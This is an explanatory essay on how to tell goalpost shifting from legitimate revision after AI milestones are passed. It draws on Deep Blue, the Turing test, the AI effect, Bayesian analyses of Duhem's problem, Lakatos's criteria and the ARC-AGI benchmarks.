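# Goalpost shifting and legitimate revision after AI milestones are passed

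## What it means to revise an AI milestone

An AI milestone is a task or event that someone names in advance as a sign that artificial intelligence has reached some level of intelligence or danger. Beating the world chess champion was one, and passing for human in a typed conversation was another. After a machine passes a milestone, people often decide that it meant less than they had thought. Critics call this *goalpost shifting*, by which they mean reinterpreting a milestone after it has been passed to protect a conclusion already held. The accused usually reply that they learned that the task was a poorer sign than anyone believed. If that is true, and they also accept what it implies for their other beliefs, they have made a *legitimate revision*. The two can be hard to tell apart because people can express both in the same words.

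Chess is the standard example. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon noted in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that people generally thought playing chess well required thinking. He wrote that a machine that played well would force them either to admit that mechanized thinking was possible or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in May 1997, many people restricted the concept so that playing chess well no longer counted as thinking.

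On one reading, people stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence to avoid calling a machine intelligent. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, described people "rushing to assure us" that the winner was not intelligent and that its victory had no bearing on the future of AI. On the other reading, they had learned that chess can be played well without a mind. David Gelernter, in *How Hard Is Chess*, an article for Time that he wrote while the match was still tied, compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. People need their minds to do arithmetic, but they conclude from the calculator that arithmetic can be done without one. On this view Deep Blue, which examined some 200 million positions a second, had a *narrow solution*, a way of passing a milestone without the broad ability the milestone was meant to reveal.

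Both articles only partly fit their readings. McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent (or at most "a little bit"), because it could do nothing except play chess, but he objected to the popular argument that blind search can never amount to intelligence. Gelernter's calculator comparison is a reason to revise the milestone, but he also wrote that computers will never have minds "no matter what amazing feats they perform". That claim rules out in advance that any milestone could count, so a person who holds it will reach the same verdict whether or not the machine's method was narrow.

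### Sufficient conditions and indicators

How people should revise their views after a machine passes a milestone depends on what they claimed beforehand. The milestone was a *sufficient condition* if they said that passing it would establish a conclusion by itself, and an *indicator* if they said only that passing it would make the conclusion more likely. Someone who said that any machine able to beat the world chess champion must be intelligent, but who denies that Deep Blue was intelligent, has to retract the original claim. Someone who called chess an indicator can keep doubting without contradiction, but they should doubt somewhat less than before unless they have also learned something about how the machine won.

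Few people say which of the two they mean, and the most famous milestone, the Turing test, is still interpreted in different ways. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed it as an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing considered success in the game sufficient for thinking, but not necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes four interpretations, ranging from a strict logical condition to probabilistic support, and favors the probabilistic one. Its evidence is Turing's own forecast, which concerned an average interrogator's chance of guessing right after five minutes of questions. A longer game with expert interrogators would be stronger evidence than a short one with novices,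 but Turing never specified how much confidence a given level of success should add.

The choice matters because the sufficient-condition reading faces a well-known counterexample. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a creature, now nicknamed Blockhead, that takes every response from a gigantic table of stored answers. It would pass any test of conversation, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. If Blockhead is logically possible and Block is right about it, passing the test cannot logically guarantee intelligence. It can still be very good evidence of intelligence, since no such table would fit in the physical universe. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber describes being torn between philosophers' conventional wisdom that the test is "hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition" and the sense that refusing to call a machine intelligent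 after it had passed a full version would be mere "orneriness".

One reason people leave the strength of the link unstated is that they never need to state it when judging humans. A person who plays good chess is thinking, so nobody asks how closely chess and thought are linked. AI researchers built the same assumption into their field. José Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, traces it to Marvin Minsky's definition of AI as the science of getting machines to do tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. Researchers who use that definition check whether the machine does the task, so they can end up with systems that solve the tasks "without featuring intelligence", as Hernández-Orallo puts it.

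The habit has carried over to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to score language models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities, so a good score on mathematics problems is taken as an ability to reason mathematically. This skips the question of *construct validity*, psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several ways to check it, including whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability, whether scores predict later performance, and whether they correlate with tests of similar abilities and only with those. These checks are demanding even for a published benchmark, and people who name a milestone in an interview rarely attempt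 any of them. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked "what's the new arbitrary measure?" and suggested the board game Go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. It would be unfair to hold Saffo to Go as a sufficient condition, since he called the measure arbitrary himself.

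Other milestones began as claims about what machines could never do. Turing collected objections of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X might be falling in love, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream or doing something really new, and observed that people usually offered no support for them. A machine that does X proves the objector wrong about X. It also proves that the machine thinks only if nothing could do X without thinking, a further claim that the objector may or may not have made.

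### Meaning, link and forecast

A person who changes their mind about an AI milestone like chess can be revising the *meaning* of a word such as "intelligence", the *link* between a task and the ability it was meant to reveal, or the *forecast* of when machines will do something.

The people in the 1996 newspaper report held quite different positions. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and a pioneer of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade. He admitted that the forecast was wrong and that he had not foreseen how much brute force would contribute. He did not change his idea of thinking, and by that standard he was content to say that Deep Blue thought. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, revised the link between chess and thought. He had once believed that chess required thought, but he no longer did. The philosopher John Searle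 appears not to have revised anything. He held that human intelligence requires consciousness, so he considered better chess no more important than better arithmetic on a calculator. A critic would need to find an earlier statement in which Searle treated chess as a milestone before accusing him of moving it.

Forecasts can also underestimate progress. In 1996 McDermott told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best human chess players, and Deep Blue did so within about a year. He misjudged the pace of progress, but that does not oblige him to call Deep Blue intelligent, because he had never treated chess skill as proof of intelligence.

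Changes of meaning are the hardest to spot, and they are easy to make with the term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). It refers to a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but definitions differ a great deal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (J. E. Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tests the claim against five families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on a ladder of capability levels, on psychological test batteries, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. Definitions based on replacing human labor gave no answer without further data. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the exact verdicts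 deserve some caution, but regardless of the scoring, a person can move from "yes" to "no" on AGI by changing definitions, with no new evidence about the systems.

The same ambiguity affects forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences in definition. If an expert's expected date moves ten years later, the expert may have changed their forecast because they now expect slower progress, or may only be using "AGI" to mean something harder to achieve.

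The meaning of a word can change without anyone being dishonest. The 2024 blog post *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* treats what counts as intelligent as a semantic question that ordinary usage settles, as it settles what counts as water. That seems right as far as it goes. But someone who promised to be impressed by "intelligence" in the old sense, and now declines because the word has acquired a new one, still has to answer the original question.

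Disputes about the link are easier to resolve because evidence about machines can inform them. Writing in Nature, Chen and colleagues argued that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence, based on a series of increasingly demanding tests. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) replies that such a series can establish general intelligence only if each test measures the ability it is taken to measure, and points out that test questions have turned up in the models' training data. A skeptic can make this reply without changing the meaning of "intelligence", and trying new questions on the models would help show whether the tests measure it.

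### The AI effect

The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting a task as a mark of intelligence once a machine can do it. Accounts of it often cite the same three sources, each of which makes a slightly different claim.

The oldest is a remark in Turing's 1950 paper about people who insist that a machine will never do X. Turing wrote that they will be unimpressed if told that a machine could do X and given a method it might use, because the method, "whatever it may be, for it must be mechanical", will strike them as "really rather base". He was describing how an explanation can make an achievement seem less impressive. He was not reporting moved goalposts, since no machine in the passage has yet done X. He also thought these objections were often the argument from consciousness in disguise. If he was right, an objector who drops X after a machine does it may be applying the same standard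 as before, which was consciousness rather than X.

In a passage usually credited to her book *Machines Who Think*, the AI historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics answered, "That's not thinking". Daring Fireball (2016) printed a version of the passage under the heading "The AI Effect". The passage describes a crowd over several decades and does not establish that these critics were the same people who had earlier said that checkers required thought. If they were different people, nobody in particular shifted a goalpost.

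The third source is a saying by the computer scientist Larry Tesler, usually quoted as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet" and cited to Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). In his curriculum vitae, Tesler writes that this is a misquotation and that what he said, around 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The only evidence for this wording is his own recollection, written down decades later, but it fits his explanation of the saying. Many people, he explains, define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine *or an animal* can do must be something else.

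Tesler's own version concerns the concept of intelligence and the pride people take in it, while the popular version concerns the label on a field of research, which can change without anyone changing their view of what intelligence is. Deep Blue is again the best illustration. IBM said on its web pages that the machine did not use artificial intelligence. Richard Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, thought this plainly inaccurate, since the machine's main search method came straight out of early AI research, though he allowed that IBM seemed to be equating AI with the simulation of human thought. He attributed the denial to marketing, because the term had become tainted after decades of broken promises. He also noticed that successful branches of AI, such as expert systems, tended to leave and set up their own conferences and journals, so that the parent field kept only its failures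 and its untested ideas.

### Alexander's three explanations

The blogger Scott Alexander gave a more recent account in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024). He lists milestones that AI has passed, from conversation and chess to the Winograd schema, a test in which a machine must work out what a pronoun refers to in an ambiguous sentence. Several AI scientists had said that no machine could solve it without true understanding, so it was unusual in being close to an explicit sufficient condition for understanding. After a language model solved it, some scientists suggested that the answers had been in its training data. Alexander accepts that they may have been right, but adds that nobody now regards the correct use of pronouns as the essence of intellect.

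He offers three possible explanations for the pattern:

- Intelligence is unexpectedly easy to mimic without having it. His example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist with simple text-processing tricks.
- Human egos are so fragile that people will always refuse to grant intelligence to machines.
- "Intelligence" always consists of parts that do not look intelligent. Once people see how something works, it turns out to be search, statistics or pattern matching, and only the systems they do not understand still seem to have the real thing.

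Alexander endorses all three explanations. To him, individual advances tend to look like mere tricks, while the whole series looks more like "culpable moving of goalposts". On reflection, he leans toward the explanation that intelligence is made up of unintelligent parts.

If mimicry is easy, people were right to downgrade the milestones, but if ego is responsible, they were shifting the goalposts. The explanation that intelligence is built from unintelligent parts undercuts one of the most common grounds for downgrading. McDermott argued in 1997 that any real explanation of intelligence will have to build it out of smaller pieces of behavior that are not themselves intelligent, and that a grandmaster's brain, seen in enough detail, would look as blind as Deep Blue. So "it's only search" cannot by itself show that a machine lacks intelligence. That requires a further argument, such as McDermott's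 point that Deep Blue could not hold a conversation about the game it had just won. All three explanations can be true if they apply to different milestones or different people, since ELIZA, for example, may have been a trick even if later systems were not.

### Skeptics, warners and promoters

Critics mainly accuse three groups of moving the goalposts. *Skeptics* doubt that AI systems have, or will soon have, general intelligence, and are accused of raising the standard each time a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (November 2025) makes this charge against nearly everyone, noting that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test that year, it barely made the news. *Danger skeptics* doubt that AI threatens catastrophe, and are accused of dismissing warning signs once they appear. Alexander's essay extends his argument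 to this pattern as well.

*Warners* argue that AI may cause a catastrophe. Critics suspect them of naming a sign of danger, seeing it arrive without disaster, and staying as alarmed as before. This dispute predates language models. In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997) divided reactions to Deep Blue's match against Kasparov between "alarmists", who saw the machine as the first of an army of superhuman intellects, and "deflationists", who saw it as an overgrown cash register. He thought both were wrong, since Deep Blue had real intelligence in one formal domain and none elsewhere.

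*Promoters* claim that AI has reached general intelligence or soon will, and they often have a stake in the claim. They can gain by lowering the bar or by replacing it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, increasingly prefers "superintelligence" to "AGI" as the name of the goal. Such wording can have financial consequences. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and some of Microsoft's rights to the company's technology last until OpenAI says it has reached AGI. Since October 2025, their agreement has required an independent expert panel to verify any such announcement.

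If people have a stake in how a milestone is judged, that is a reason to check their earlier statements, but it does not prove that they moved the goalposts. As Aguilera Briones points out, a definition is not false because its author profits from it. Commercial interests also do not always favor grand claims. In 1997 IBM had the most to gain from Deep Blue's victory, yet it advertised the machine's limitations. Van Gelder's explanation was that IBM did not want the public to cast it as Dr Frankenstein.

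## How much a passed milestone should change a belief

Before 1997, someone who believed that chess requires thought and that computers cannot think had good reason to expect a computer to lose to the world champion. Deep Blue's victory meant that at least one of the two beliefs was wrong, but it did not show which. Philosophers of science call this the *Duhem problem*, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. He pointed out that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself, because they need further assumptions (about their instruments, for example) to derive a prediction from it. If the prediction fails, at least one of the ideas being tested together is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one ought to be changed" (quoted in Dietrich and Honenberger, 2018, *Duhem's problem revisited*).

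Astronomers faced the problem when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams, working independently, kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Observers found that planet, Neptune, a year later. Le Verrier then tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, and he believed in it until he died. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's theory of general relativity explained Mercury's orbit without it. The psychologist Samuel Gershman tells both stories in *How to never be wrong* (2018).

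An AI milestone has the same structure. The two claims are:

- *h*: this system lacks general intelligence.
- *a*: no system can do the task without general intelligence.

"General intelligence" here means whatever broad ability people hoped the milestone would reveal. If *h* and *a* are both true, the system will fail. If it passes, at least one of them is false. A skeptic can keep *h* by giving up *a*, but can't keep full confidence in both.

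### Strevens's formula

The philosopher Michael Strevens worked out in 2001 how much confidence a person should lose in *h*, and Gershman later applied the result to everyday beliefs. Suppose a skeptic is 90% sure that a system lacks general intelligence. Supposing that it does, they are also 90% sure that the task requires general intelligence. Before the test, their confidence divides into three parts:

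- 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) that the system lacks general intelligence and the task requires it
- 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) that the system lacks general intelligence but the task can be done without it
- 0.10 that the system has general intelligence

The pass rules out the first possibility. The other two add up to 0.19, so the skeptic divides each by 0.19 to make them add up to 1 again. The new probability of *h* is 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47.

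Written generally, with P(*a*|*h*) for the probability of *a* supposing that *h* is true, the formula is:

new P(*h*) = P(*h*) × (1 − P(*a*|*h*)) / (1 − P(*h* and *a*))

If the skeptic had given only even odds that the task required general intelligence, the probability of *h* would fall from 0.9 to about 0.82. The table gives the new probability for other starting points.

| P(*h*) before the pass | If P(*a*\|*h*) was 0.5 | If it was 0.9 | If it was 0.99 |
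|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The more firmly someone endorsed the test, the more they have to concede when an AI passes it. Someone who called the milestone a sufficient condition, and meant it literally, set P(*a*|*h*) at 1, so the probability of *h* falls to zero. If they called it only an indicator, P(*a*|*h*) was below 1, and *h* keeps some probability.

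In the bottom row, a skeptic who was 99% sure that the system lacked general intelligence is still 91% sure after it passes a test they trusted at 0.9. Gershman stresses that this stubbornness is not by itself a sign of motivated reasoning, since it follows from the rules of probability and a strong starting belief. Remaining a skeptic after the test is therefore not enough to show that someone has shifted the goalposts.

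The skeptic must, however, trust the test much less. If their initial trust in it didn't depend on whether the system had general intelligence, that trust should fall from 0.9 to about 0.08. They can no longer tell the public that a machine that does this task must be intelligent, and they should be wary of saying so about similar tasks.

The formula applies to promoters too. Suppose a promoter is 90% sure that a new model is AGI, by their own definition, and 90% sure that any AGI could do routine office work. If the model turns out to be unable to do such work, they should be only 47% sure that it is AGI. They may decide that office work was a bad test, but they also have to lower their confidence that the model is AGI.

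### Objections to the formula

Strevens's formula assumes that the pass affects *h* only by ruling out the combination of *h* and *a*, so the pass must have been equally likely under all the remaining possibilities. Gershman notes that the formula does not hold if the evidence bears on *h* in any other way, but thinks such cases are probably rare. The philosophers Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that the assumption is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies Duhem's problem. Strevens replied that they had misinterpreted his approach, which was meant to isolate the part of the change in *h*'s probability that comes from refuting the combination.

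Whoever was right about the general case, the assumption is usually false for AI milestones. A machine without general intelligence may fail a task even if the task doesn't require general intelligence. People could in principle have built a narrow chess champion in 1970, but nobody had the hardware. Suppose that a machine without general intelligence has a 50% chance of passing if a narrow solution exists, and that a machine with general intelligence has a 90% chance. The skeptic who started at 0.9 for both claims should then compare 0.09 × 0.5 with 0.10 × 0.9, and their confidence in *h* falls to 0.33 instead of 0.47. In cases like this, the formula leaves skeptics too confident in *h*.

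Gershman defends the assumption as a description of how people think. He argues that people consider only a few explanations at a time and prefer those under which what they saw was almost certain to happen. In one experiment he cites, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. But even if he is right about how people think, a person who reasons this way about a chess computer may still give the narrow explanation too much credit. Gershman also calls it an unresolved question whether people are rational in the way his model describes.

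Others prefer an older solution by the philosopher Jon Dorling. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, for example, compares the two solutions and favors Dorling's. Dorling asks how probable the evidence is under each combination of claims, so he does not need Strevens's assumption. His main example is an acceleration of the moon that did not match calculations from Newton's theory. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, sets out his numbers in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997). Scientists start 90% sure of Newton's theory and 60% sure that friction from the tides is too weak to matter. They think the observed acceleration is 50 times as probable if tidal friction matters as it is if friction does not matter and Newton's theory is wrong. Their confidence in Newton's theory then barely changes, from 90% to 89.7%, while their confidence that tidal friction is too weak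 to matter falls from 60% to 0.3%.

When a system passes an AI milestone, skeptics usually can't justify putting nearly all the blame on the test. Newton's theory survived in Dorling's example because no plausible rival would have led anyone to expect the anomaly. With an AI milestone, *h* has an obvious rival, namely that the system has general intelligence. A pass is quite likely if that rival is true, which is why the milestone was chosen.

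### Conservation of expected evidence

A skeptic might try to avoid all of this by saying that the pass means nothing. Whether they can depends on what they would have said if the machine had failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent warner, gave the rule its usual name in the 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The probability that a person gives to a claim now must equal the average of the probabilities they would give it after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is:

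P(general) = P(general|pass) × P(pass) + P(general|fail) × P(fail)

Here "general" means the system has general intelligence, the opposite of *h*. The skeptic from the previous example gives this a probability of 0.1. They think a general system would pass with probability 0.9, and a system that is not general would pass with probability 0.05 (a 10% chance that a narrow solution exists, times a 50% chance that the machine has it). Their overall probability of a pass is therefore 0.135. A pass would raise their probability of general intelligence from 0.1 to 0.67, and a failure would lower it to about 0.01. The average of these two values, weighted by the probabilities of a pass and a failure, equals their starting probability of 0.1.

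If failing a milestone would have counted against the machine, passing it must count in the machine's favor. A skeptic who cited computers' weak chess as evidence that they could not think had to treat strong chess as at least some evidence that they could. But the two results can differ greatly in strength as evidence. If a job applicant cannot add two and two, that is excellent evidence that they are not a mathematician, but if they can, it is barely evidence that they are. Critics of skeptics sometimes overlook this difference. How far a pass should move someone's belief depends on how surprising they should have found it.

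Yudkowsky's essay illustrates the mistake with witch trials. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described how accusers treated an evil life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because they believed witches pretended to be virtuous. A skeptic who grows more confident when machines fail a test, but no less confident when they pass, makes a similar mistake. So does someone who worries more about AI when a model misbehaves and also when it behaves well, on the grounds that it must be hiding something. This is hard to detect from a single case, because only one of the two results happens. Spee could see the pattern because he dealt with many accused women. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance.

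The rule also limits how people may respond to progress they expected. In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a common pattern in which a company releases a new model such as GPT-4, people try it and are impressed, and many who had not worried about AI risk become much more worried. Becoming more worried makes sense if they did not expect AI to improve so much so soon, or if they got other surprising evidence, such as experts quitting their jobs over the risk. But if they fully expected a model like GPT-4, they should have been worried already.

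### Learning of a narrow solution

Probability theory supports the usual defense against the charge of goalpost shifting, but only up to a point.

Suppose the skeptic learns after the pass that the task has a narrow solution, and now thinks that a system without general intelligence would pass with probability 0.6, not 0.05. Everything else stays the same. The calculation becomes:

P(general|pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.14

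Without the discovery the result was 0.67, so the skeptic has a good reason to withdraw most of what the pass would have made them concede. But 0.14 is still higher than 0.1, and it will stay higher as long as a general system is more likely to pass than a narrow one. To get back to 0.1, the skeptic would have to think that both kinds of system were equally likely to pass. (They could even go below 0.1 for a task at which narrow machines do better. Instant, flawless long division is a sign that one is dealing with a calculator.)

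The skeptic learned of the narrow solution only after the pass, but they would have arrived at the same 0.14 if they had known about it from the start. So a revision is not illegitimate merely because it came late.

The source of the 0.6 does matter. Some people count the pass twice. They reason that because the machine passed and obviously is not intelligent, the task never required intelligence, so the pass is no evidence at all. But the original calculation already allowed for the possibility that the machine had found a narrow solution, which is the only reason the answer was 0.67 and not 1. To raise the 0.05 any further, a skeptic needs separate evidence, such as an examination of how the machine works or an obviously narrow program that does the same task.

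It also matters whether the evidence concerns the task or the machine. Learning that some narrow program could pass makes the pass weaker evidence, but learning that *this* machine passed by looking up stored answers makes it almost no evidence, because the machine would have passed that way whether or not it had any other abilities. The skeptic then returns to about 0.1, where they started, with no new reason to think that the machine lacks general intelligence.

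### A record of failed milestones

Someone who has been wrong about several milestones should also trust their own judgment less when they choose the next one. For example, they may have said that chess required general intelligence, then said the same about Go and conversation, and later decided that each was a poor test.

A *beta distribution*, which works like a running tally of successes and failures, is a simple way to model this. Suppose a person's trust in their own milestones starts at Beta(9,1), as if they had already seen nine good tests and one bad one. The mean is 9/10, so they give the next milestone a 0.9 chance of being a good test. If four more milestones turn out to be bad tests, the tally becomes Beta(9,5) and the mean falls to 9/14, or about 0.64.

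If they now name a fifth milestone, their confidence in it should be 0.64. By Strevens's formula, a pass would then lower their confidence that the machine lacks general intelligence from 0.9 to about 0.76, whereas it would fall to 0.47 if their confidence in the milestone were still 0.9. A person with a bad record is therefore entitled to concede less when a machine passes their next test, provided they say beforehand that the test is only a modest indicator. If they announce the fifth test with the same confidence as the first, they have not learned from the other four, and they should concede as much as that confidence implies.

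A milestone counts as a failure in the tally only if the machine that passed it lacked general intelligence. The skeptic may not be entitled to assume this, because it is usually the point in dispute. The philosopher Elliott Sober describes a similar difficulty with medical tests in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004). He imagines a company that tries out a tuberculosis test on 1,000 people who have the disease and 1,000 who do not. The test comes back positive for 997 of the sick people and 2 of the healthy ones. Then a new patient, whose condition nobody knows, tests positive. If he is sick, the company should raise its estimate of how often the test detects the disease to 998 out of 1,001. If he is healthy, it should raise its estimate of the false positive rate to 3 out of 1,001. Until it knows whether he is sick, it can only state both revisions conditionally.

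A skeptic who counts every pass as a false positive assumes that every machine that passes lacks general intelligence. They should instead weight each pass by the probability they assign to the machine lacking general intelligence. One certain false positive would cut the 0.90 to 0.82. The skeptic in the first example put that probability at 47% after the pass, so the pass should cut the 0.90 only to about 0.86.

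People who warn of catastrophe can keep the same kind of tally. If someone named four signs that catastrophe was close, and all four appeared but no catastrophe followed, they should put less trust in a fifth sign. Their record is similarly hard to score, because a catastrophe that has not happened yet may still happen.

### Where the numbers come from

These calculations need probabilities that almost nobody writes down in advance. People say that chess "requires thinking" without saying whether they are 60% or 99% sure. After a machine passes the milestone, they can choose whichever number makes their current opinion look consistent.

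Mayo raised this problem against Dorling. She compared his method to a homework exercise in which students are given the conclusion that scientists reached and must find starting probabilities that justify it. If scientists had been 90% sure about the tides and 60% sure about Newton's theory, the same arithmetic would have led them to reject Newton's theory. Her paper appeared before Strevens's, but his formula has the same weakness. Two people can see the same machine pass the same test and reach opposite conclusions without breaking any rule. Someone who starts with 0.9 for *h* and 0.5 for the test ends at 0.82 for *h*, while someone who starts with 0.5 for *h* and 0.9 for the test ends at 0.09.

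Mayo anticipates the reply that some starting probabilities plausibly describe what scientists believed at the time, while others do not. She allows that this may be true, but argues that describing scientists' beliefs does not show that those beliefs were justified. Sober agrees, arguing that if the probabilities are only personal degrees of belief, the solution gives nobody else a reason to blame one claim rather than the other. Gershman does not try to answer this objection because he wants to explain how people think, not how they ought to think.

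The objection is decisive if the question is whether a machine is intelligent. It is weaker against using the formula to detect goalpost shifting, because that charge concerns whether someone's present view fits their earlier one. Personal degrees of belief are the right evidence for that, provided someone recorded them.

For the question about the machine, Mayo's alternative is more useful. She argues that scientists do not accept an excuse for a failed prediction until it has evidence of its own, and that they can test the excuse without first deciding whether the main theory is true. Dietrich and Honenberger reach the compatible conclusion that scientists cannot locate the error by logic alone, but can with further information about the system. In one of their examples, Lucien Cuénot reported in 1905 that crossing yellow mice produced yellow and other-colored offspring in a ratio of about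 2.55 to 1, while Mendel's theory predicted 3 to 1. W. E. Castle and C. C. Little kept the theory and rejected an unstated assumption that all the embryos were equally likely to survive. They proposed that embryos which inherited yellow from both parents died. The litters were smaller than usual, as this explanation predicted.

A skeptic can likewise predict what else should be true if a machine passed by narrow means. The philosopher Imre Lakatos's test for telling good revisions from bad ones also centers on whether a revision leads to new predictions of this kind.

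Even without recorded probabilities, Strevens's formula can expose some inconsistent accounts, because any two of its numbers determine the third. Suppose a skeptic says that before a machine passed a test, they were 90% sure it lacked general intelligence, and that they are 85% sure now. If they have learned nothing else since, they cannot have thought there was more than about a 37% chance that the test required general intelligence. If they say they are still exactly 90% sure, they must have thought there was no chance. An old interview in which they called the test decisive would then be hard to explain.

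## Criteria for telling revision from goalpost shifting

Few people record the probabilities that such calculations require. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way of judging revisions without them. When a prediction fails, supporters of a theory usually save it by changing some other assumption. Lakatos called the change *progressive* if it leads to new, testable predictions and *degenerating* if it only protects the theory from the failed prediction.

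Neptune is the standard example of a progressive change. The astronomers who blamed an unseen planet for Uranus's odd orbit also worked out where that planet should be, and Johann Galle found it with his telescope. The usual contrast is with the followers of Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the center of the universe. When the planets did not move as expected, these astronomers added epicycles, small circles that travel around larger ones. The additions fit the known movements but predicted nothing new. (Historians doubt that anyone really kept piling circle upon circle, but the story illustrates the pattern.)

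Lakatos also cared whether the new predictions came true. Le Verrier's Vulcan was the same kind of change as Neptune and also gave observers somewhere to look, but they found nothing there. In Lakatos's terms, it was theoretically but not empirically progressive.

The 2026 essay *Summits and Goalposts* applies the distinction to AI. It compares passed milestones to false summits, which look like the top of a mountain until a climber reaches them. People who revise progressively say what they now think is missing, build a new test for it and make new predictions. People who revise degeneratively only add reasons why the latest success does not count, to protect the conclusion that AI isn't intelligent. The essay's main example of progressive revision is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests.

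### The ARC-AGI tests

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. On this definition, great skill at one task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough programming or training data. To measure learning instead, Chollet published the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or any knowledge that a four-year-old would lack.

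People find the puzzles easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private set. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o had reached only 5% by 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet called the jump "surprising and important" and wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would have to change.

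ARC Prize, the organization Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025. The new version kept the format but made the puzzles more complex, for example by combining several rules or using symbols the solver must interpret. Each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest scored 24%.

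Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the puzzles with simple games that come without instructions. Players have to explore, guess the goal, learn how the game works and plan their moves. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people playing for the first time, so it comes closer than the earlier tests to measuring how efficiently a player learns a skill. People could solve every game. The best AI system at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, as Buntz (2026) reported in the trade magazine R&D World.

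By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had nearly saturated all three tests. The late scores below are from ARC Prize's *Results*, except the 70.3%, which is from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Test | What it added | Early score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles, each with its own rule | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Combined rules and symbols to interpret | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | 95.8% |
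| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games without stated rules or goals | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, at launch) | 100% or 70.3%, depending on the setup |

The two scores for ARC-AGI-3 come from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. With the "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard harness, at 81.2%.

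### Evidence of a new kind of overfitting

In January 2026, before models had mastered ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and Knoop's team, which makes the benchmark, reported a reason to trust it less. A model *overfits* when it memorizes its training examples without learning a general pattern. The team keeps the official test puzzles private to guard against this, but it argued that models could now overfit in a looser way. If the private puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model trained on many public puzzles can do well on the private ones without being equally good at unfamiliar problems.

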